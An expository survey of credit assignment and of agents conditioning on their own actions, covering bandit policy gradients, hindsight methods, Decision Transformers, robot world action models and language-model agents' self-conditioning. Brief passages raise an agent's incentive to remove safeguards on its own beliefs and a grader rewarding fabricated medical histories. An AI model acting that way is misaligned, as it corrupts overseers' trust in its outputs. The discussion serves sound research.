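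Because the average in the previous calculation is zero, the agent can subtract a fixed number, called a baseline, from every reward without changing the average step. The baseline may even vary with the agent's situation, as Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) note in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*. With a baseline of 0.5, a pull that earns no reward makes the agent less likely to choose that arm again, so the agent learns from every pull instead of only from the rewarded ones.

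### Inferring the action from the reward

Reward weighting uses the agent's action but doesn't require the agent to infer anything from it. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, found a use for such an inference, in which the agent reasons backwards from an outcome to the action that probably led to it. If the bandit agent knows only that a pull paid, the probability that it pulled L is

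P(L | reward) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Before the reward, this probability was 0.5, so the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Multiplying the average reward of 0.5 by this ratio gives 0.8, the true value of L. For R, the ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which gives 0.2. In general,

Q(a) = E[r × P(a | r) / P(a)]

By Bayes' rule, the ratio P(a | r)/P(a) equals P(r | a)/P(r), so weighting by it turns an average over all pulls into an average over pulls of one arm. A ratio of 1 means that the action did not change the probability of the outcome. In their main formula, Harutyunyan and colleagues infer actions from later states and add the immediate reward separately. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) proves the version above, which also covers the immediate reward and so applies to a bandit.

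The table shows how far θ moves after each possible pull at p = 1/2, leaving out the learning rate. The hindsight column assumes the agent knows the exact hindsight probabilities.

| Result of the pull | Probability | Own action as data | Reward-weighted | Reward minus 0.5 | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L pays | 0.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.3 |
| L pays nothing | 0.1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
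| R pays | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.3 |
| R pays nothing | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Variance | | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The three methods that use the reward have the same average but differ in noise. When R gives a reward, plain reward weighting moves the agent towards R, whereas hindsight moves it towards L, because a reward is more likely from L. A simple baseline also provides most of the noise reduction.

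The agent learns the hindsight probabilities by predicting its own past actions with the outcome as an extra input. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) describes this as turning credit assignment into supervised learning. Self-prediction is useful here because the outcome contains information that wasn't available when the agent acted. In a bandit, the agent could just as easily count how often each arm gives a reward. The method may have an advantage in long tasks, where an action can have many consequences but a given outcome may have only a few plausible causes.

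Harutyunyan and colleagues use the agent's hindsight probabilities only to assign credit, unlike methods that choose actions by conditioning on a high return. On the four questions, the agent records its actions, predicts them, doesn't count them as evidence about the world, and samples them from a separate policy.

### When the inference goes wrong

The hindsight probabilities depend on the agent's current habits. Suppose the agent has learned to pull L 90% of the time but still uses the probabilities from when it pulled each arm equally often. Its average reward is now 0.74. Multiplying this by the outdated ratio for each arm gives L a value of about 0.66 (0.74 × 0.8/0.9) and R a value of 1.48 (0.74 × 0.2/0.1), so the agent would value the worse arm more than twice as highly as the better one. As in the box game, the agent's inferences from its actions are less reliable when its account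 of how it chose them is inaccurate. Ramesh and colleagues point out that designers therefore usually train hindsight models only on the latest data.

The inference also goes wrong if there is a confounder, but choosing by a random draw rules that out. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) shows that if the agent observes, roughly speaking, everything that influences its choices, ordinary conditional probabilities give the correct result for what another action would have led to.

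*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a gambler whose inclination towards one of two slot machines is a sign of which machine will pay. The gambler would triple the payout rate by always playing the machine they are not inclined to play. Under the proposed rule, the gambler notices the inclination, compares the expected payouts of following and resisting it, and then chooses. This treats the inclination as an observation and the final choice as an intervention.

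A different difficulty arises when the outcome reveals which action was taken. Suppose L gives red tickets and R gives blue ones. If the agent infers its action from the ticket, the hindsight probability of the arm it pulled becomes 1. The update is then the same as in REINFORCE, so the benefit of using hindsight disappears. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, prove that this happens to state-based hindsight whenever each sequence of actions leads to a different state. Detailed states such as camera images come close to meeting this condition.

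Their remedy, counterfactual contribution analysis, infers the action from the reward alone or from a description of the rewarding object. For each action, it computes a contribution coefficient, the hindsight ratio minus 1. After a payout in the bandit, the coefficient is +0.6 for L and −0.6 for R. They prove in a simplified setting that, as long as the description still determines the expected reward, the noise is lower the less the description reveals about earlier actions.

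That method still handles immediate rewards as REINFORCE does. Ramesh and colleagues extend hindsight to those rewards and prove that this never increases the noise in a bandit if the hindsight probabilities are exact. In one of their tests, only the first of 50 actions matters, and random rewards follow at nearly every step. Their method, using a learned hindsight model, was the fastest of those compared. It did far worse than an actor-critic method in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing where useful feedback comes quickly. Actor-critic methods train one component to predict future reward and another to act on those predictions. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that it is hard to infer which action was responsible for the reward when speed, tilt and leg contact all affect it.

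Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. After a successful attempt, they put the outcome into the model's prompt and measure the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. Actions with higher probabilities get more credit. They compare this with GRPO, a common training method that gives every action in an attempt the same credit. With a model of about 7 billion parameters, the success rate on a shopping task was 66.1% with GRPO and 73.8% with their method. On a set of household tasks, it was 77.6% with GRPO and 91.4% with their method.

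These gains show that the scores are useful for training, but not that they are accurate hindsight ratios. The formula divides each hindsight probability by the probability of the same action before the outcome was known. Tan and colleagues divide instead by the average hindsight score of all the actions in the attempt. Opening the only door in a room should have a ratio of 1, since the agent would do it whether or not it later succeeded. Dividing by the average may give it extra credit because it is predictable. *GraphHCA* (2026), a later method for language agents, also identifies estimating the hindsight distribution as the main practical difficulty.

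### Why actions have no error signal of their own

Hindsight methods get information about actions by training an extra predictor. Demski (2019) argues in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that something like this may be unavoidable, because prediction and action receive different kinds of feedback. He calls his argument intuitive and conjectural.

To learn, an agent needs updates, meaning changes that are more likely than not to be improvements. Demski says prediction gets updates "for free". If the agent predicted no payout and the arm paid out, the agent knows it should have assigned a higher probability to a payout. The agent learns less from feedback on an action. A reward at step 32 may be due to something the agent did at step 12. Even if the agent knows which action earned 1 point, it doesn't know what the alternatives would have earned, so it can't tell whether 1 point is good or bad.

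The usual solution is to learn a model first. An actor-critic agent learns to predict its future reward, and predictions have a direct error signal. If the predicted reward rises after an action, the action was probably good. Demski calls the need for this extra step the gradient gap.

To build its model, a capable agent must decide what is worth predicting and how much computing time to spend on it. These decisions are also actions, and the agent can judge them only by their eventual benefits, so it faces the problem of assigning credit again inside the model. Letting rewards shape the model directly could corrupt it, as when the bandit model learned to expect payouts from both arms.

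Demski's historical example is John Holland's classifier systems, which began in the 1970s. In these systems, small rules passed credit to one another for useful work, and some rules accumulated a lot of credit by activating useful ones without contributing anything themselves. Demski infers that a learning agent seems to need a protected part whose only goal is accuracy, and another part that uses its predictions to act. He finds this unsatisfying, partly because an agent pursuing its goals might have an incentive to remove the protection.

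In the comments, a reader named Rohin made the most effective reply, that REINFORCE learns to act without a critic. Demski first answered that the method depends on dividing experience into episodes, so that each reward belongs to a known group of actions. Rohin suggested crediting all earlier actions, with less credit for older ones. Demski objected that this was just a crude, fixed model of which actions matter. He then partly conceded, reasoning that the undeserved blame and credit an action receives should average out over time, and accepted the method as a plausible counterexample.

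The bandit example supports Rohin's view, because the reward-weighted learner's average step is right even though one pull in ten moves it towards the wrong arm. But the learner faces the same choice at every pull. Demski's remaining concern is that the errors cancel only if the agent keeps returning to similar situations, which may not happen in real life within any useful time. The policy gradient therefore refutes the claim that learning to act always requires a predictive model, but learning without one may still be impractically slow.

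Rohin also mentioned evolution, which improves behaviour without predicting anything. Demski replied that in evolution many genomes are tested in each generation, each with its own result, while an agent sees only the result of the action it took.

Another commenter proposed Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings according to what each member adds. The agent would rerun the decision without each contributor and see how much worse the result was. Demski answered that an agent acting in the world needs a model to rerun a decision.

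Li and colleagues use Shapley values in this way. They take a recorded attempt, replace some of its actions, and simulate what would have happened from there. They aim to separate skill from luck, which they argue hindsight methods often fail to do. In their example, the first action leads either to a branch where the last action determines the reward, or to one where a coin flip does. While the agent still acts at random, both branches give a reward half the time, so the agent can't tell from the reward which branch it took. A hindsight method that conditions on the reward therefore gives the first action no credit. That is correct for the agent's current policy, but it ignores how much better the agent could learn to do in the skill branch. Li and colleagues' method accounts for this potential, but it requires the simulations that Demski said an agent would need.

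Several readers questioned whether the protected part is a problem. One compared his own beliefs to a pocket calculator, a tool that can serve his goals without sharing them. He thought the danger would come in the middle of training, when a system is clever enough to interfere with its own beliefs but not yet wise enough to want them accurate. He also suggested that human brains let goals influence what people look at and how strongly they learn from it, without letting goals decide what the evidence shows. Demski largely agreed, and added that it would help to give the predictive part access to the acting part's plans, so that it could correct for attempts to mislead it.

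## Models trained on recorded actions and observations together

The bandit agent learned from its own pulls. Many robots and game-playing programs learn instead from a log, a stored record of another agent's observations, actions and rewards. Learning from a log is safer and takes fewer resources than letting an untrained system experiment. It also lets developers treat control much like text prediction. They write each episode as one long sequence and train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict parts of it. To act, the system predicts the next action, carries it out, and adds the action and the new observation to the sequence.

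The best-known early example, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), represents each step of an episode as a return-to-go, a state and an action, in that order. The return-to-go is the total reward from that step to the end, which developers can calculate because the episode is already over. Since it comes before the action, the network learns which actions went with which totals. After training, the user enters a desired total, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the target is 10 and the first step earns 3, the network predicts the next action for a remaining return of 7.

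The Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on nine datasets from simulated walking robots, where 100 is an expert's score. Plain imitation averaged 46.4, and CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action, averaged 63.9. Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the highest-scoring part of each dataset. With plentiful data, this could match the Decision Transformer, which suggests that the desired return given to the model mainly selects which recordings it copies.

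The Decision Transformer learns to predict only actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduces the Trajectory Transformer, which learns to predict states and rewards as well, so it is a full joint model of the recorded player and its world. It chooses actions by beam search, a method from language processing that extends several candidate sequences at once and drops the weaker ones. Here the search generates probable continuations and keeps those with the highest predicted reward.

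Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), falls between the two. It is a single network of 1.2 billion parameters trained on 604 tasks, including Atari games, image captioning and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. All the data goes into one sequence, but the training loss counts only text and recorded actions, so Gato never learns to predict the images and sensor readings it receives. Gato isn't given a desired return either. Instead, the developers mostly removed weak episodes from the log, and they start Gato on a control task by showing it a successful demonstration. It scored more than half as well as the expert on over 450 of the 604 tasks.

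| System | Input | Learns to predict | Chooses an action by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | Desired returns, states, actions | Actions | Predicting what goes with the desired return |
| Trajectory Transformer | States, actions, rewards | All of them | Searching for sequences with high predicted reward |
| Gato | Text, images, sensor readings, actions | Text and actions | Continuing from a demonstration |

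All three now belong to the history of the field, although *Decision Titan* (2026) still builds on the Decision Transformer.

All three systems record and predict their own actions. Those actions can still work as evidence when the training target leaves out observations. Suppose the recordings show an electrician who knows which of two wires is dead, marks it and cuts it without testing. A network trained to predict only her actions would mark a wire at random and then cut it without testing. The network never predicts whether the wire is live, but its own mark affects its next action just as evidence that the wire is dead would.

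### Crediting an action for luck

Asking a model for a high return can go wrong even when the recorded player had no information that the model lacks. Suppose a log contains 1,000 rounds of a game with two actions. The safe action always pays 5. The gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. The player chose each action half the time, so the log has about 500 safe rounds, 50 winning gambles and 450 losing ones.

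If the user asks for 10, the model looks for the action that goes with a return of 10:

P(gamble | 10) = (1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

The model therefore gambles every time and earns 1 on average. If the user had asked for 5, it would have taken the safe action and earned 5. A larger log or a better network would not help, because the model is already correct in predicting that every round that earned 10 was a gamble. But selecting those rounds also selects for the player's luck, which the model cannot reproduce by repeating the player's action.

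The hindsight methods in the bandit example also infer the action from the reward, but they don't make this mistake. Seeing a reward of 10 doubles the probability that the action was the gamble, from 1/2 to 1, and 5% of all rounds end with that reward, so the gamble's estimated value is 0.05 × 10 × 2 = 1. This calculation includes the losing rounds, which add zero to the total, while a return-conditioned policy leaves them out.

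Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove in *You Can't Count on Luck* that such a policy reaches a requested goal consistently only if each action's possible outcomes are as likely in runs that reach the goal as they are overall. The gamble fails this condition because it wins 10% of the time in the whole log but 100% of the time in rounds that paid 10. They add that the problem didn't show up in the usual tests because Atari games and simulated walking involve little or no chance.

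Their remedy, ESPER, relabels each recording. A network sorts the recordings into groups. Training favours groups that help predict the player's actions and penalises groups that help predict the world's responses, so that luck can't determine the grouping. Each recording then gets its group's average return as its label, and a return-conditioned policy learns from these labels. In the example, ESPER would label every gamble 1 and every safe round 5. Asking for 5 would select the safe action, and no recording would have the label 10.

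Paster and colleagues tested this on three games of chance, scaled so that the best possible average is 1:

| Game | Conditioned on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random element in opponent's play | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The other standard remedy is to estimate average returns, which is how CQL solves the gambling game. Planning with a joint model is safe only if the planner also averages over the world's possible responses. The Trajectory Transformer's search instead selects those responses along with the agent's actions. In the example, the possible continuations are a safe return of 5 (probability 50%), a losing gamble (45%) and a winning gamble (5%). A search that keeps the two most probable continuations would pick the safe action. A search that keeps all three would pick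 the winning gamble, as if the agent could choose to win.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a different weakness as the central limitation of Decision Transformers, namely their difficulty with stitching, or combining the good parts of separate recordings. If one recording has a good start and a bad end, and another has the reverse, neither has a high return for the model to copy. Several later variants try to improve stitching.

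### Retraining a model on its own actions

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested two ways in which a model that predicts its training data perfectly can still act badly. One is self-delusion, as in the prize-or-frog game. They tested it with a padlock game, in which the lock opens when its 15 switches match a secret code. A player flips one switch per turn. Ten settings of the code are the same in every game, and five change. The recorded experts know the whole code, so they never flip a switch that is already right.

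A small transformer trained on these games can learn the ten fixed settings but has to guess the other five. Once it has flipped some of those five, it predicts that the lock will open, because an expert would have flipped them only if the code required it. Douglas and colleagues measured the error as the relative entropy between the model's forecast of success and the true probabilities. The error was 1.386, the value for a model that assigns probability 1 to an event whose true probability is 1/4.

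They then let the model play, labelled each game with its real result, and trained the model further on these games. Its forecasts became much more accurate, with the error falling to 0.177, but the share of locks it opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model that had learned only from random play opened 0.05%. A player who knows the ten fixed settings and flips each of the other five switches once passes through 6 of their 32 combinations, and so would open about 19% of locks.

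Unlike the counterfactual training of Ortega and colleagues, this method needs no expert who knows the hidden fact. The model only has to act while that fact varies independently of its choices, and then receive the true result. It needs these results because, as in the bandit example, an agent that trains only on its own actions learns nothing on average.

The other failure, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence, concerns the agent's future actions. They illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. The best plan is to choose three diamonds, which always wins. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

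Suppose the log contains only players who choose at random. After a first diamond, they win one time in four, because they still have to choose two more diamonds. After a first heart, they win one time in two. A model asked for a win therefore starts with a diamond with probability

P(diamond | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

But if this model started with a diamond, it would always win, because it would go on to choose diamonds, the only moves that lead to a win from there. It avoids the best opening because it predicts its later moves from the random players' habits. Idealised agents that plan around their own predicted actions can underestimate their own later choices in the same way. The Trajectory Transformer has a milder form of the problem. Its search is guided by predictions of future reward, and Janner and colleagues note that these reflect the player who produced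 the log, not the planner.

Retraining helps here too. If the model learns from its own games and is again asked for a win, its new probability of choosing each opening is the old probability times that opening's chance of winning, rescaled. The table shows the results for several rounds of the card game, calculated from these rules.

| Policy | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
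| Model asked for a win | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on a best policy in any finite game that ends in a win or loss, provided the original players gave every action some probability. The process cannot correct a badly chosen goal. In the earlier example, every round that pays 10 is still a gamble however often the model retrains, so a user who keeps asking for 10 will keep earning 1.

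Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on noughts and crosses, starting from a model that had learned from all 255,168 possible games. The model played against an opponent that moved at random, scoring 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw. When it was asked to win and moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round of retraining and 0.83 after two. The measured gap between the policy asked to win and the model's ordinary predictions fell from 4.48 to 4.05 after the first round, then rose to 4.63 after the second. The theorem guarantees only that this gap disappears in the limit, so the result doesn't contradict it, but two rounds are a weak test. The experiments used small models on artificial games, and they leave full-scale language models for later work.

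### What a joint model leaves out

Retraining corrects a model's account of actions it takes but adds little about actions it never takes. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, study this limit by adding an agent model, which predicts actions for any sequence of observations, to the environment model and the joint model. The environment model has to cover any actions that someone might supply, while the joint model covers only what one particular agent and its environment produce together.

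They compare the models by the number of states each one needs. Two histories belong to the same state if they lead to the same predictions about every future the model covers, so the number of states measures how much of the past the model must store.

Their example is a machine with a hidden bit. The action "reset" replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin flip, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent gets a reading of the bit that is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, here 0.1.

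Let p be the probability that the bit is 1, given the history. If the agent holds, the next reading is 1 with probability

0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8 × p

By Bayes' rule, each reading of 1 while the agent holds multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by 9, and each reading of 0 divides them by 9. Starting from even odds, successive readings of 1 take p to 0.9, 0.988, 0.9986 and so on, never repeating a value. Each value gives a different forecast for the next reading. An environment model has to cover arbitrarily long runs of "hold", so it needs infinitely many states.

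Now connect the machine to a simple controller. It resets, then holds once. If the reading after that hold is 1, it holds once more before resetting, and if the reading is 0, it resets at once. The agent model needs three states, one for each point in this routine. The joint model needs five:

| Next action | Readings since the reset | Probability that the bit is 1 | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
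|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Any | Irrelevant | 0.50 |
| First hold | 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| First hold | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Second hold | 1, 1 | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| Second hold | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the controller is about to reset, what it has learned about the bit no longer matters, because a coin flip will replace the bit. The joint model can discard that information and still predict the whole interaction perfectly.

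The saving causes a problem when the agent wants to plan. Suppose the agent now has to name the hidden bit, and a mistake would have serious consequences. Holding for longer would help, since four readings of 1 in a row would make it 99.98% certain. But the controller always resets after three readings at most, so the joint model assigns zero probability to a fourth reading without a reset. The model therefore can't predict what that reading would be, because the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

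Baltieri and colleagues show that a joint model does determine a restricted environment model, which can be used to answer questions only about actions that the agent sometimes takes. Any other question leads to a "sink" state that returns an error symbol forever. In the example, this model has six states, the five in the table and the sink. If the controller occasionally held for a random length of time, every question would have an answer, but the joint model would also need infinitely many states.

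A trained network has no such error symbol and returns a prediction for any action, even one for which its data provides no basis. A planner that searches freely over actions tends to find the ones whose results the model overestimates. Janner and colleagues therefore regard it as an advantage that their joint model proposes only actions similar to those in the log. This restriction also prevents the planner from finding a better action unlike any in the log.

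### Robots that generate video and actions together

In robotics, joint models have become common because video is plentiful and recordings that include motor commands are scarce. *Unified World Models* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains one network on both kinds of data. The network models the joint distribution p(a, o′ | o) of a short sequence of actions a and the future image o′, given the current image o.

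The network is a diffusion model. In training, the program adds random noise to an example and the network learns to estimate that noise. To generate something new, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Zhu and colleagues give the action and the future image separate noise levels, and vary the two independently during training. An input at full noise contains no information, so the network has to average over everything it might have been. An input with no noise is simply a given fact. The settings therefore turn one network into four:

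| Question | Distribution | Action | Future image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: what would the demonstrator do now? | p(a \| o) | Generated | Full noise |
| Video prediction: what will happen next? | p(o′ \| o) | Full noise | Generated |
| Forward prediction: what will follow this action? | p(o′ \| o, a) | Supplied without noise | Generated |
| Inverse prediction: which action led from one image to the other? | p(a \| o, o′) | Generated | Supplied without noise |

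The same technique lets the network learn from ordinary video, which has no recorded actions, because full noise can take their place. Zhu and colleagues report that training on data with and without actions produced more robust policies than imitation alone.

They also say that the model comes to understand how actions cause changes in images, but supplying a noise-free action only conditions on that action and does not intervene. If the demonstrator knew something that the camera couldn't see, the forward mode would make the same error as in the prize-or-frog game. A separate forward mode lets the robot predict the result of a particular action, but the prediction can be correct only if the training data is suitable.

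By 2026, researchers were calling such systems world action models. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) handles policy, forward and inverse tasks as different patterns of given and missing tokens in one sequence of video, audio, text and actions. *GreenWAM* (2026) trains a single set of weights on seven such tasks. The model predicts video in three quarters of its training examples and the robot's movements in the rest, either from a finished video or together with a predicted one. *Learning Transferable Dynamics Priors from Action to World Modeling* (2026) starts with a model that predicts the results of actions and adapts it into a policy that generates actions and video together.

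The main alternative is a cascade, in which one model generates a video of the task and a separate inverse model works out the movements between its frames. The two models can learn from different data, but the tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) warns that mistakes in the generated video carry over into the robot's movements. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes a shift towards joint designs, where learning to predict video also shapes the part of the network that produces actions. According to *HWAM* (2026), a system called Fast-WAM learns from video prediction but, when it acts, predicts its actions directly from the current observation, without first generating a video.

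Forward prediction still matters to developers who want to test a new policy inside a model before running it on a robot, because the policy may take actions that no demonstrator took. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares nine ways of feeding actions into the same video model. All nine versions learn from simulated recordings that include actions an expert would not take. The test compares the path of the robot's gripper in the generated video with the path that the same commands actually produce.

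## Language-model agents that read their own outputs

World action models store movements and images as different kinds of data, so the network can tell them apart. A language-model agent, by contrast, uses text for almost everything. The instructions it receives, its reasoning, its commands and the environment's responses form one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one network assigns probabilities to all of them.

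### How a written word becomes an input

To write a word, the network reads the sequence so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token from those probabilities and adds it to the end of the sequence. The network then reads the longer sequence and repeats the process, which engineers call the autoregressive loop. Suppose a user asks for a weekend trip in Italy, and the model gives Rome a probability of 0.4 and Turin 0.1. If the routine draws "Turin", the model will then recommend Turin's museums, because the word is now as fixed an input as the user's question.

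An agent adds a second, slower loop. The model writes a command, such as a search query, in an agreed format. The surrounding software stops generation, runs the command and adds the result to the sequence. As Waites explains in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself* (2026), this software also keeps the conversation history and sends it back to the model with every call. A separate program therefore holds the agent's record of its own past and can shorten or rewrite it.

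Nothing in the tokens shows who chose them, so the network computes the same activations for a given sequence whether it sampled the last word itself or a programmer typed it. Developers therefore label each message with special tokens, called role tags, that mark it as coming from the user, a tool or the assistant (the model itself). Software inserts these tags, so they can be wrong. Some interfaces let a developer write the first words of the assistant's reply, known as a prefill, and the model then continues from words it did not choose.

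The network's internal state is a less direct clue to whether a word was inserted. Before each word, the network computed which words were likely, and it can still access those computations later. An inserted word may not fit those predictions. But the predictions show how expected a word was, not who chose it. An ordinary word inserted by a developer could be mistaken for the model's own, and "Turin", which the model did produce, could be mistaken for an insertion.

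A language-model agent records, predicts and samples its own outputs, which answers three of the four questions. The fourth, whether it treats them as evidence, is harder to answer because the network has no list of hypotheses whose probabilities a researcher could inspect. To test this, researchers have to change the model's past text and see what it does next.

### Learning from other people's text and from its own

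In pretraining, the network learns to predict text by people who often knew things they didn't write down. A model can therefore make the prize-or-frog mistake in ordinary prose. Doctors don't prescribe penicillin to patients they know are allergic, so a model that writes a penicillin prescription without any information about the patient's allergies may then confidently write "no known allergies".

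In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the policy gradient makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable. The model now has to continue from its own mistakes, which were not in its pretraining data. If prescribing without asking about allergies leads to low scores, the model can learn to ask first. But if the grader gives a high score to an attempt that invents a clean medical history, training makes such inventions more likely.

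*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) explains why developers start with other people's text anyway. That text records what people learned by trial and error, so the model begins with methods that an agent would take a long time to discover alone. But the model may describe a plan fluently and still be poor at judging whether it could carry it out.

### Which tokens count in training

A tool-using agent's transcript mixes text that the model wrote with text that it only received. Developers usually train on the first kind alone, a practice known as loss masking. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

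L = −Σ mₜ × log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where the mask mₜ is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for all others. Masking a tool result doesn't hide it. The model still reads the result, and training still adjusts how the model uses it, because the later tokens that do count depend on it. The mask only removes the pressure to predict the result.

In reinforcement learning, the mask follows from the policy gradient because the terms for the world's responses drop out. Without the mask, rewarding a coding agent for passing its tests would also reinforce its prediction of the word "passed" in the test program's output. The agent would then learn to predict success after any edit, as the bandit model learned to predict a payout from both arms.

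The alternative is to train on the tool results too, but with the ordinary prediction loss and no reward:

L = (reward-weighted loss on the model's own tokens) + λ × (prediction loss on tool results)

The number λ sets how much the predictions matter. This extra term can correct beliefs the model inherited from people. Suppose that tests pass 90% of the time in recorded programming sessions, because programmers usually run them once they think they have fixed the fault, but only 50% of the time after the agent's own edits. With the mask, nothing in training directly corrects the inherited forecast of 90%, whereas the extra term moves it towards 50%, which is right for an agent that doesn't know what those programmers knew. Ortega and colleagues' training procedure treats observations the same way, since its network learns from the real results of its own choices.

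| Training | Who wrote the text | Tokens that count | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Other people | All | Prediction |
| Reinforcement learning with masking | The model, users and tools | The model's own | Reward |
| Reinforcement learning with result prediction | The model, users and tools | The model's own and tool results | Reward for the first, prediction for the second |

Long results can dominate training when a model learns to predict them. If a 50-token command returns a 5,000-token web page, the page makes up 99% of the tokens that count in training, and much of it may be dates, advertisements and random identifiers that no model could predict. Developers then need a small λ or a way to select the parts worth predicting. Better predictions also help only if the agent uses them to choose its actions.

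### Errors planted in the history

Once a model's own text is in the sequence, it may affect later predictions in ways unrelated to its content. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task that required no planning or prior knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total without writing out any reasoning.

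Almost every model got the first turn right. But even the best of the seven open models in the first test, which had 32 billion parameters, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs went on, even though each turn required the same small sum. Each turn is scored by comparing its total with the previous one, so an early mistake doesn't automatically make later turns wrong.

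The model's accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because the text contained its earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

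Increasing model size largely removed the effect of length, but not the effect of planted errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if their history was clean, but they still got worse as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at continuing a text in its existing style, which here includes mistakes.

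Sound inference could have this effect. Suppose a predictor assigns 90% probability to a careful writer, who gets 2% of sums wrong, and 10% to a careless one, who gets 30% wrong. Its expected error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. After a single error, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the careless writer to 62.5%, and the expected error rate rises to about 19.5%. That is a reasonable forecast for someone else's text, but if the predictor samples its own next answer from the forecast, it is about four times as likely to get that answer wrong as it was before the error. As in the Pólya urn, the agent creates a tendency by taking its own behaviour as evidence of one.

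The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models when thinking was enabled, meaning that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. It may also have helped that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reason afresh each time. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Writing out steps was not enough by itself, because Gemma 3 models that reasoned only when the prompt told them to still got worse. That comparison is weaker evidence, since those models needed their old reasoning in the history and the researchers had to fabricate it.

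Asking a model to check its previous total had mixed results, partly because the checking used up the available text length. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked well, but only because this task never needs anything older. To look for self-conditioning in real agents, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' annotated records of failed runs. They judged that something like it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, 33% on a shopping task and 48% on household tasks, though they call these judgements subjective.

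Later studies extend this result more than they replicate it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models tend to repeat a command they have just seen fail, even when the feedback is perfect. It describes earlier work by Yang, who found more errors in retries when the failed attempt stayed in context. Yang recommended clearing the text before retrying, but this also removes the diagnosis of the error.

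*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, 47.5% of later errors of a different type, and 56.8% of later errors overall. An agent's record of a mistake may therefore help it if the record also contains the repair. But these figures are correlations, and some types of error may be easier to recover from every time they occur.

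### When a clean history misleads

The running total was only text, so replacing a wrong answer with the right one removed the error completely. An agent that has sent an email or changed a database can't undo that by editing its history. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied 319 situations in which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had entered a wrong value. They froze each situation, edited the history but not the grid, and handed the task to one of two newer models. The table shows how many of the next few unfinished or wrong entries the newer model got right.

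| History given to the new model | Entries right |
|---|---|
| Original, with the error visible | 50% |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Original plus a truthful note giving the correct value | 66% |
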